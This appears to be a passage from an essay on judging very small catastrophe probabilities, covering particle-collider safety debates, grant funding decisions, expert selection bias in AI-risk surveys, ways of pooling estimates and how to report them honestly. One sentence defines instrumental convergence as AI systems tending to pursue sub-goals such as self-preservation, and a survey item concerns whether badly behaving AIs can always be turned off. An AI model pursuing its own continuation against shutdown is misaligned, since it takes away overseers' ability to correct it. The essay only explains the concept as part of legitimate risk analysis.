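Scientists had set such limits for themselves before. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the theory at Los Alamos, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment. Researchers would then check well in advance whether the experiment could meet them, and experts with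 no stake in it would take part in the debate. Kent did not expect everyone to agree on a number, but argued that scientists who judge a risk acceptable without a prior standard may seem to be defending a decision they have already made.

### The probability that the argument is wrong

Even if everyone agreed on 10⁻¹⁵, it is hard to see how a calculation could show that a risk was that low. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) argued that anyone who claims such a limit must be at least that confident in every assumption behind it. Playing devil's advocate, he looked for assumptions that might fail. If only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit. If strangelets last between a millionth of a second and a million years, those made in space would decay before they reached a star, while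 one made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth.

The Brookhaven team reasonably replied that the assumptions needed to defeat the astronomical evidence would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. A flaw in the proof of safety would not prove that the collider is dangerous. To decide what to do, we need to know both how likely the argument is to be flawed and how likely a catastrophe would be if it is.

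Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that a safety report's argument is sound. The report can only give the probability of X on the assumption that A is true. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If there is such a flaw, the reader gives catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × one in a billion, or just under one in a billion, to the overall probability. The case where it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all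 of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

The effect is much smaller when the calculated probability is high. With the same two guesses of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
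| 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 1 in a million |

Once the report's figure is far below one in a million, lowering it further has almost no effect on the total probability of disaster. Lowering it from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹⁵, for example, would reduce the total by only 0.1%.

Allowing for a possible flaw in the calculation raises an estimate of one in a billion, even if the flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. The estimate can fall by at most one in a billion, but it can rise by far more. The same reasoning would lower an estimate close to 100%.

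The 5% estimate in the running example would also hardly change if the argument behind it were as solid as the one in the imagined report. But that 5% may be only a guess, and the formula can lower an estimate as well as raise it. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind the 5% is unsound, and the hazard is only 0.1% likely to arise in that case, the formula gives about 2.6%.

### Theory, model and calculation

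To judge how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory is the general science, such as the laws of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case, for example by deciding which planets matter for the path of an asteroid. The calculation works out what the model implies. All three have to be good enough for the purpose, so:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

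Experts have made mistakes in each part. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was far too low, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

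There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues borrow rates from other fields. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

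These figures make a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 look optimistic, but they measure that rate only indirectly. Many of the statistical errors were slips in rounding or copying, which need not affect a paper's conclusion. Hospital staff may also have less time than physicists to check their arithmetic. On the other hand, journals do not retract every paper with a serious flaw. The collider literature itself contains slips, and Kent's accidental doubling went uncorrected in his published critique for more than a decade.

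The supernova argument has about thirty steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. That is far higher than 2 in 100 million, but it is the chance of a flawed argument rather than of a catastrophe. The possibility of error would add more than 2 in 100 million to the risk only if the chance of catastrophe, given an error, were above about 1 in 150,000. A physicist who trusts the separate theoretical case against strangelets could reasonably put that chance lower.

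In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. Nobody could observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they calculated a risk below 10⁻¹² per year, which is lower than the original limit. The episode supports the view that safety arguments often contain flaws, although correcting this one did not reveal a danger.

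A second argument helps if it would still hold when the first failed. Suppose each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is 1 in 1,000, the second term in the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument would also ruin the second, both fail together 1 time in 10,000, and the term falls only to one in ten million. The Moon and supernova arguments share some assumptions about cosmic rays and how strangelets break up, so they are not fully independent.

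### A guess inside the formula

The hardest number to justify is P(X|not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. They apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They say it would be overly bold to assume this without an argument, but a critic could say the same about assuming a higher chance.

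The guess matters less for some decisions than for others. Suppose a second team could check the RHIC safety case for $1 million, would find any flaw, and could stop a dangerous experiment in time. At $10 million per life and with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the check would be worth its cost if the experiment had more than about a 1 in 60 million chance of killing six billion people when the safety case was flawed. Cancelling an experiment worth $10 billion would require that chance to be above about 1 in 6,000. Someone unsure whether that chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million could still support the check, but not necessarily the cancellation.

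One objection is that the same reasoning would justify fear of anything, since nobody can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so it seems just as likely that not dropping it would be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. With strangelets, they do not cancel out, because there is a specific mechanism by which running the collider could cause disaster. This reply rules out the silliest cases, but it does not establish how plausible a mechanism must be before people should worry about it, and an inventive critic can always describe another one.

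They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the probability would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. The calculation assumes that the one in a million is right if their method is, so the doubt about P(X|not A) remains.

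### How CERN answered the next alarm

In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. Two years later, two groups showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN study concluded that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody has observed. After a prominent physicist questioned the theory in 2004, CERN commissioned more work.

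The resulting study, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, combined three arguments. Several theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, so any made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth or other bodies. The survival of those bodies would show that the black holes were harmless. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails, but they still thought the safety report should not be the final word.

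CERN's official answer, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), found no risk from strangelets and concluded that microscopic black holes present "no conceivable danger". It noted that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth for billions of years at energies above those of the LHC. According to the review, black holes should decay by Hawking radiation, but it also gave arguments that would hold if they did not. The conclusion did not include a probability.

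Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, thinks physicists deliberately left numbers out after their experience with RHIC. At a CERN talk, John Ellis, who worked on the review, agreed with a colleague that he had been wise to avoid the word "probability". CERN's chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* that staff had been told to say the probability was zero, rather than very small. The wording also grew stronger from one document to the next. Giddings and Mangano found no significant risk, the safety review found no conceivable danger, and CERN's policy committee then spoke of "proof" that the machine was safe.

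One reason to avoid numbers is that people may read an upper limit of one in 50 million as a prediction that one run in 50 million will end the world, when the true risk may be zero. But a claim of "no conceivable danger" also depends on the argument being sound, and without a number or a stated chance of error, outsiders cannot compare the risk with any standard they have agreed on. The Earth's survival since then has not settled the question, because it would almost certainly have survived even if the risk had been as high as any of the RHIC limits.

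### What a court could examine

A judge asked to stop an experiment cannot easily choose between the physicists' calculations. Johnson, a legal scholar, gives three reasons. First, the only people who understand the danger are usually connected with the experiment, and all five members of the LHC review group came from CERN's own theory division. Second, the assessment may need knowledge that the experiment is meant to provide. For example, by Giddings and Mangano's figures, a stable black hole might consume the Earth in 300,000 years if there is one extra dimension, but would need billions of years if there are several more. Third, as Ord and colleagues argued, the chance of a mistake in the assessment can be much larger than the calculated risk.

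Johnson proposes that courts examine the people and institutions behind a safety assessment. Courts could ask whose careers depended on the result, how the organisation treated dissent, and how much the argument relied on the assessors' discretion. A short, simple argument leaves less room for bias than a long one with many choices of model and data. In the LHC case, he thinks the assessors' ties to CERN and the complexity of their argument are reasons for scepticism, but he does not claim that the machine is dangerous.

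Johnson's second proposal is to compare what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall called the risk of dangerous black holes at the LHC essentially nonexistent. Writing about the financial crisis, she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and that risk assessments can fail because of factors nobody anticipated. Johnson finds the contrast revealing, and Randall herself admitted that she did not quite know how to deal with the limits of relying on experts. But particle physics has passed far more precise tests than models of mortgage lending, so someone could consistently trust it more.

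Johnson's approach would help a court estimate P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed. It would be of little help in estimating how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument failed, and biased experts can still be right. The court would also need a standard for how much risk to allow. One American appeals court declared that a court of equity will not gamble with human life "at whatever odds", which, taken literally, would stop almost any large project. A more modest order could require the laboratory to pay for a second team to look for faults in the safety case, as both Kent and Ord's group recommended. Its members would probably still be particle physicists with friends at the laboratory, but they would have a professional reason to look for mistakes.

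## When a researcher's own estimate justifies funding

When researchers apply for a grant to study a danger, the main evidence they can offer may be their own opinion. They want funding, whereas a laboratory that hires a second team to look for flaws in its safety case already has funding and wants permission to run its machine. In the running example, the applicants for the $50 million programme might write that the hazard has a 3% chance of arising. The funder has to decide how much to infer from that figure, given that the applicants want the grant.

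### The line an estimate has to clear

The funder only needs to know whether the hazard is more than 0.05% likely to arise, not whether the applicants' 3% estimate is correct. The programme breaks even at 0.05% if each life is valued at $10 million, which makes the lives it would save if the hazard arose worth $100 billion. At 3%, its expected net value is $2.95 billion, and it would still break even if the applicants had overstated the probability sixtyfold.

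The break-even probability depends on the other figures, though. It rises tenfold if the programme's effect is ten times smaller, and tenfold again if the funder could save lives elsewhere at a tenth of the price.

| Reduction in the chance of catastrophe, if the hazard arises | Funder pays up to $10 million per life | Up to $1 million | Up to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% |
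| 0.1 points | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.01 points | 5% | 50% | Never worth funding |

An estimate of 3% is high enough to justify funding in only three of these nine cases. In the bottom-right case, the programme would be a poor use of money even if the hazard were certain to arise.

*Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) distinguishes whether a research project is worth pursuing at all from whether it is worth pursuing ahead of its rivals. A ministry that values every life at $10 million and can raise more money is mostly asking the first question. A foundation with a fixed budget has to compare the project with other grants, so its threshold is the cost of saving a life through its next-best grant. The same 3% estimate could therefore justify funding by the ministry but not by the foundation.

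### How much the grant would change

The estimate of the programme's effect usually has the least support of any number in the application. A funder who doubts the 3% risk estimate can look for surveys or forecasts, or ask independent specialists. But hardly anyone except the applicants will have thought about what this particular programme would achieve.

Several things also have to go right before research makes anyone safer. Suppose a successful result, fully applied, would cut the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. The team has an even chance of finding such a result, there is an even chance that the people who control the hazard would apply it, and there is a one in five chance that nobody else would have found it in time. The expected reduction is then 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or a quarter of a point, and the break-even probability is 0.2%. If each of the three chances is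 really half as large, the expected reduction is one-eighth as large and the break-even probability rises to 1.6%, so three modest errors in the same direction can bring it much closer to 3%.

The funder can also run the calculation in reverse. If it accepts the 3%, the programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least a sixtieth of a percentage point. The same number mattered in Thornley's story of the stranger and the coin. The applicants can then explain why they expect a larger reduction.

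### Paying to find out

A funder who gives the applicants' figure little weight might put the probability of the hazard at 0.02%. The programme then has an expected benefit of $20 million and costs $50 million, so it loses $30 million in expectation and the funder should refuse. A smaller study may still be worth funding first.

If the funder could learn for certain whether the hazard will ever arise, the answer would be no in 9,998 cases out of 10,000, and it would keep its money. In each of the other two, it would run the programme and gain $99.95 billion. The expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it is called the value of information. Here it is 0.0002 × $99.95 billion, or about $20 million, which is the most the funder should pay for certainty.

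A real study would either raise an alarm or not, and would sometimes be wrong. An alarm would change the decision only if it raised the hazard's probability from 0.02% to more than 0.05%. To do that, the alarm must be more than 2.5 times as likely when the hazard is coming as when it isn't.

| Chance of an alarm if the hazard will arise | Chance of an alarm if it won't | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
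| 100% | 0% | $20 million |
| 80% | 10% | $11 million |
| 50% | 10% | $5 million |
| 50% | 20% | Nothing |

In the first three rows, a $1 million study is worth buying, although the $50 million programme is not. The study in the last row is informative but has no value to the funder. Its alarm would raise the probability from 0.02% to 0.05%, and at 0.05% the funder is indifferent between paying for the programme and refusing it.

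The study also has to finish in time. If the programme would be half as effective by the time the results came in, certainty would be worth $10 million instead of $20 million. If the results came too late for the programme to help, they would have scientific interest but no value for this decision.

Certainty about the hazard is worth most, about $50 million, at the break-even probability. Below that, its value falls in proportion to the probability, and at 0.001% even a perfect study is worth only $1 million. At 5%, which is above break-even, certainty is worth $47.5 million, because there is a 95% chance that a study would show the programme is unnecessary and save the whole $50 million. But if waiting for the answer made the programme 1% less effective, the delay would cost $50 million. A funder who accepts the 5% estimate should therefore start the programme at once and pay for studies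 alongside it.

Learning whether the programme would help can be worth far more than learning about the hazard. If the funder accepts the 3% estimate, it may still think the programme is as likely to raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point as to lower it by one. Knowing for certain which it would do would then be worth about $1.5 billion. The applicants may have spent their effort on the hazard when they should have studied the programme's effect.

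The case for cheap studies is also easy to abuse, since anyone can ask for a million dollars to look into a frightening possibility. If a funder paid for studies of a thousand unrelated hazards, each with a true probability of 0.02%, the chance that none of them ever arose would be about 82%. The billion dollars would still be well spent if each study had an expected value of $5 million. If the true probability were 0.001%, the same studies would be worthless, because an alarm five times as likely when the hazard is coming as when it isn't would raise the probability only to 0.005%.

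### Research now or later

The case for paying early depends on how much less late research would achieve, and that depends partly on when the danger would arrive.

Suppose the applicants' 3% is made up of a 1% chance that the hazard arises within ten years and a 2% chance that it arises later. Running the programme now would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point in the early case, but by only a tenth of a point in the late case, because the hazard would probably look different by then and other people would have worked on it. The early case is half as likely as the late one, but it contributes $1 billion to the programme's expected benefit, five-sixths of the total, while the late case contributes $200 million.

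*broad timelines*, from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons for aiming AI safety work at scenarios in which AI arrives early. In those scenarios, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, less will have changed between the research and its use, and the writer thinks the danger is greater. The writer also gives a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, so early arrival is not unlikely by this estimate.

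These are reasons to design research for early arrival if the funder is going to pay now, but they don't settle whether it should. A funder who waited ten years and then ran the same programme would get nothing in the early case but the full effect in the late case. The expected benefit of waiting would be $2 billion, compared with $1.2 billion for paying now. If the two probabilities were reversed, paying now would be worth $2.1 billion and waiting $1 billion.

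One reason to wait is that a fund earning 5% a year would turn $50 million into about $81 million over the ten years, and its managers would know more about the hazard by then. But some research has to happen in order, and a field with no trained people can't put $81 million to use quickly. A modest early grant that trains researchers may make a large late programme possible. In the example, the funder does best to run both programmes if it can, since each would repay its cost many times over at 3%.

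### Who makes the estimates

The funder can't tell from any of this whether the hazard is more than 0.05% likely. The people who know most about it are often the ones who want the grant, and they were probably worried before they became experts.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes this effect in predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. People who are optimistic about AI progress, for reasons that may have little to do with expertise, are more likely to become AI researchers. AI researchers should therefore predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people would after becoming well informed. In one collection of predictions, the median researcher working on AGI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher in other areas.

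The effect on a survey can be very large. Suppose a thousand scientists hear about a hazard, and 900 of them put its probability at 0.1% while 100 put it at 10%. If one in a hundred of the less worried scientists and half of the worried ones go on to study it, the new field has 59 members. Their median estimate is 10%, compared with 0.1% among the original thousand, and their mean is about 8.5%, compared with about 1.1%. The survey results are higher even though everyone has answered honestly and no one has yet learned anything about the hazard.

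AI Impacts admits that expertise could produce the same gap. In the forecasting tournament, the AI specialists underestimated AI progress less than the superforecasters did, so enthusiasm for a subject can accompany greater knowledge of it. A funder can try to separate the two by asking applicants what they believed before they entered the field and what changed their minds. If most of them first put the risk at 0.1% and raised it to 10% after a particular result, the funder can examine that result. But if they already believed 10% when they entered, their current estimate is better evidence of why they chose the field than of how large the risk is.

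People with striking opinions are also more likely to voice them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten imaginary authors who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collects the predictions will find only early ones. The personal estimates of extinction risk that reach the public can be skewed in a similar way. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% while publicly backing another researcher's warning. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million would have had less reason to speak.

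In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100, from any cause. The audience at the Harvard event gave even higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between that audience and the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the question and the time that had passed. People in a selected group can still disagree widely. When 44 people working on long-term AI risk estimated in 2021 how likely it was that too little technical safety research would drastically reduce the value of the future, one answered about 2% and another 98%.

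A survey can check for some of these biases. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes efforts to measure whether the researchers who responded differed from those who did not. That check leaves out people who heard about a hazard, found it unconvincing and never entered the field.

### Sceptics and self-interest

Sceptics are self-selected too, because people who find a danger implausible seldom spend years reading about it and so may never encounter the best arguments for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he wrote to. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

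| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

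The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. That's reasonable, but the survey can't show whether learning the concepts makes people worry or worrying makes them learn the concepts. The safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only about seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through a single fellowship.

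Income can influence opinions too. A safety researcher's salary may depend on other people taking the danger seriously, and an engineer's may depend on people not taking it seriously. But self-interest is a poor guide to what a person will say. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned probabilities of doom of about 10–25%, as Growiec and Prettner note, and have continued to build the technology. A cynic could explain those figures as advertising for a powerful product, and would have explained low figures as an attempt to avoid regulation. Because self-interest could explain either answer, it gives the funder no reason to adjust the estimate up or down.

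A funder can learn more by asking how likely the applicants would be to give the same estimate if the hazard were not real. Nearly everyone who applies for money to study a danger will give it a probability of a few per cent or more, since people who put it at one in a million mostly work on other things. To justify funding, a funder who starts at 0.02% would need to think the applicants 2.5 times as likely to say "3%" if the hazard is real as if it isn't. The estimate alone is often too weak as evidence, but the argument behind it may be strong enough, as may an estimate that goes against its author's interest, such as a high figure from someone who sells the technology.

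Kent wanted the people judging an experiment's risks to include experts with no stake in it. There may be no such experts on a new and speculative hazard, because nobody has yet been paid to become one. The funder can still pay someone from a neighbouring field to look for mistakes, and can promise the same fee whatever they find.

### A physicist's table of credences

Kent has since made a case for research that rests openly on his own numbers. Kent argues in his 2026 paper that physicists may have about thirty years left to steer their subject before AI takes over. Discoveries that could affect the development of AI itself would matter most. If some deeper physics underlies quantum theory, it might allow much more powerful computers, and he would prefer people to find it while they are still designing AI systems than to leave it to AI systems that are designing themselves. The paper ends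 with a table of his credences, or subjective probabilities, which includes these:

| Hypothesis | Kent's credence |
|---|---|
| Gravity is not quantum | 25% |
| Some measurements reveal more than quantum theory allows | 10% |
| Such measurements give much more powerful computing in theory | 4% |
| They do so in the medium term | 1% |
| New laws of physics are connected with consciousness | 20% |
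| Those laws give much more powerful computing in theory | 12% |
| They do so in the medium term | 1% |

Setting the numbers out like this lets a critic disagree with one step at a time. Someone could accept the 10% for new kinds of measurement and still put the chance of a useful computer far below a tenth of that. Kent expects many readers to find his probabilities high. He replies that thoughtful physicists disagree about the underlying questions, and that scientists have usually been overconfident in the theories of their day.

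Kent has also bet the physicist Renato Renner one case of wine against a hundred that physics will have gone beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040. If each cares only about the number of cases, the break-even probability is 1 in 101, so Kent is acting as though the chance is at least that high and Renner as though it is no higher. The bet is some evidence that Kent means what he says, although it is consistent with a credence well below those at the top of his table.

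Kent writes that credences a thousand times smaller than his (1 in 100,000 instead of 1%) would still justify supporting research programmes, as long as worries about Pascal's mugging don't require a drastic reduction in the stakes. Whether he is right depends on figures missing from the table, which describes the impact of each hypothesis in words, such as "Technological and AI revolution", and has no row for how much a research programme would change. In the text, Kent asks whether a human-friendly future is significantly more likely if people make the discovery, but says he has no definitive answers.

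To fill the gap with illustrative numbers, we can combine Kent's 1% with the assumptions that a programme would raise by one percentage point the chance that people make the discovery first, and that making it first would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The programme then lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, that reduction is worth $80 billion. If the credence is a thousand times smaller, the reduction is worth $80 million, which would still justify a $10 million programme. If both assumed effects are also ten times smaller, it is worth $800,000, which is less than the programme costs.

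So Kent's claim could be true, but a thousandfold margin in one factor gives little assurance when nobody has estimated the others. With the smaller credence, the programme's chance of averting extinction is also one in a billion, well below the one in a million that Lewis was prepared to defend. It is also debatable whether the programme would reduce the risk overall, because people who discovered a much better way to compute might build more dangerous AI sooner.

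Kent accepts that a large product of probability and impact is not enough to justify funding. He says a funder also needs to look for other hypotheses with similar or larger products, since his is only one of many. He calls his paper a manifesto for a research programme, a key part of which would be to scrutinise how plausible each hypothesis is. A small grant for that scrutiny is much easier to justify from his table than a large one for the physics.

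### Combining several estimates

A funder who distrusts one researcher's estimate can ask several researchers. If three of them put the hazard at 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%, the funder has to combine the estimates into one. The mean is 3.4%. The median, or middle value, is 0.1%, and so is the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together. These three methods respond very differently when one researcher changes their answer.

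| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, 0.1%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.001%, 0.1%, 30% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.14% |
| One in a trillion, 0.1%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |

For ordinary forecasts, the choice of rule for combining them matters much less. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with a meteorologist who has to advise the governor of Florida when three models give 10%, 25% and 70% for a hurricane. The mean is 35%. Logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 31%. The governor would probably make the same preparations either way.

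*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each of several rules for combining estimates gives the correct answer. Averaging is correct when one of several accounts applies and nobody knows which. If one of the three researchers has the right model of the hazard, and each is equally likely to be the one, the funder faces a one in three chance of a 10% risk and should use the average, 3.4%, which is also the figure an expected-value calculation needs. But averaging gives a third of the weight to each panel member, even a crank.

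The geometric mean suits estimates that draw on the same evidence and differ because each person's judgement is off by some multiple. If one researcher's estimates are habitually ten times too high and another's ten times too low, multiplying them cancels the errors. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), logarithmic pooling gives more weight to experts' low probabilities than averaging does, and typically performs better on real data. Those data come from settled questions, though, so they offer limited guidance on hazards that may never arise. A single researcher's estimate of one in a trillion also pulls the panel's combined estimate far below the break-even probability.

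The median protects against extreme answers in both directions, so it is a sensible choice when some people may be careless or may exaggerate to win a grant. But it also leaves out what the outlying researchers know, even if the one who says 10% is the only person who has done the relevant experiment.

Under all three rules, agreement between researchers adds nothing to the combined estimate. If two researchers both started at 0.1% and both arrived at 1% after finding separate, independent evidence, the funder should multiply the strengths of the two pieces of evidence, which gives a combined probability of about 9%. If their evidence was the same article, the combined probability is still 1%. So the funder has to find out where the estimates came from before choosing a rule. The rules also don't correct for selection. In the imaginary field of 59 scientists, the mean, the median and the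 geometric mean would all overstate what the original thousand believed.

For the original programme, the choice of average hardly matters, because 3.4% and 0.1% are both above the break-even probability of 0.05%. If the programme's effect is ten times smaller, the break-even probability rises to 0.5%, and a funder who uses the mean will pay while one who uses the median or the geometric mean will refuse. If one of the three researchers is right, finding out which one would be worth about $30 million, because in two cases out of three the funder would save its $50 million and lose very little. Studying why the researchers disagree may therefore be a better use of money than arguing longer about how to average their estimates.

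### What funders say they do

Public science agencies rarely ask for expected-value calculations. The US National Science Foundation tells reviewers to judge a proposal on its intellectual merit and broader impacts, and a reviewer can score both without stating the probability that a danger is real.

Some private funders come closer to the expected-value approach. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy wrote that it was open to work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. Even if the hazard is 3% likely to arise, the programme in the running example has only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of averting a catastrophe, so its funder would have to accept a much higher chance of failure than 90%. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it did not expect to be able to justify every decision fully in writing. Where it can't, it relies on the judgement of its staff,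 and staff who choose to work on a risk are self-selected in much the same way as the researchers.

The Future Fund, a grant-maker that collapsed in 2022, published its own estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control, given AGI, and invited people to change it. The estimate was 15%. The fund treated a move to 7% or 35% as a major update, and would have changed direction at 3%. All of these figures are far above a break-even probability of 0.05%, so a funder that valued a life at $10 million would have funded good research at any of them. The differences still matter to a fund with a limited budget, because a fivefold drop in the probability makes every grant in the field a fifth as valuable relative to other grants. When a fund publishes its thresholds, applicants and critics can also see which disagreements could affect its grants.

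### Asking for money with a low estimate

A researcher who thinks a danger will almost certainly never arise can still ask for money to study it. Scientists do something similar when they work on a theory they don't yet believe. Fischer separates accepting a theory from pursuing it, and argues that it can be rational to pursue one that has less support than its rivals. Otherwise no new theory could gather the evidence it needs. When Copernicus began working on the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, he had no complete system to rival Ptolemy's. On one recent reading, he judged that more work on the old system was unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting again.

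The probability matters more for the $50 million programme than it did for Copernicus. Fischer is mainly concerned with research that increases knowledge, which can succeed even if the theory is false. The programme exists to prevent deaths, and it will prevent none if the hazard never arises.

A researcher who puts the hazard's probability at 0.1% can consistently say that it is very unlikely and that the full programme is worth $50 million more than it costs. At 0.02%, they can ask for a $1 million study but not for the programme. At 0.0001%, even certainty about the hazard would be worth only $100,000, so they should ask for less than that or work on something else. In each case they must also estimate what their own work would change, and accept the same reasoning from a rival with equally good numbers.

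Applicants should also be able to name a result that would make them stop asking for the money. If they would want the full $50 million whatever a $1 million study found, they give the funder no reason to pay for the study, and the funder has to judge the programme application on the existing evidence.

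## How to report such estimates honestly

Applicants who name a result that would change their minds have supplied one part of an honest estimate. The funder also needs to know exactly which event the number refers to, how the applicants arrived at the number and how wrong it could be. Journalists, officials and campaigners may leave out much of this when they repeat the number.

### What a complete statement contains

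"Experts say there is a 10% chance of disaster" could describe at least two surveys about AI, although they asked about different outcomes under different conditions. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 10% was the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, it was the median for a catastrophe that could leave most people alive, and the estimate assumed rapid AI progress.

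An honest report of the panel's result is longer:

> A 2026 expert panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly until 2030 and matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, and 2% if progress is slow. These are the experts' judgements, and nobody has a tested model that could confirm them.

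The applicants for the $50 million programme should say more than this, because they are asking for money. They could write something like the following.

| What the funder needs to know | What the applicants could write |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | An accident of this type kills a million people by 2100 |
| Conditions | Nobody runs our programme or a similar one |
| Probability | 0.6%: a 3% chance that the hazard arises, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does |
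| Source | Our own judgement, not the output of a model |
| Range | 0.1% to 10% for the hazard arising: the values we think a colleague with the same evidence could defend |
| Evidence for | One laboratory result suggests that the mechanism works |
| Evidence against | Nobody has observed it outside that laboratory |
| Stake | The grant would pay our salaries for five years |
| What would change the estimate | If a repeat of the experiment failed, we would lower the 3% to 0.02% and withdraw this application |

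A range is no use without an explanation of what it covers. "0.1% to 10%" might be the spread of opinion in a group, one person's uncertainty, or a model's results with different inputs. A narrow spread of opinion does not show that the evidence is good, since everyone may have read the same article. Like Lohn's triplets, the two rows on evidence separate evidence for a catastrophe from evidence against it.

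An honest report also defines the event carefully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A probability that covers all three outcomes is not a probability of extinction. Someone who predicts extinction also has to explain why the damage would reach everyone and why every attempt to stop it or recover from it would fail. The paper gives no probability, but its list of steps helps readers see which parts of an argument lack evidence.

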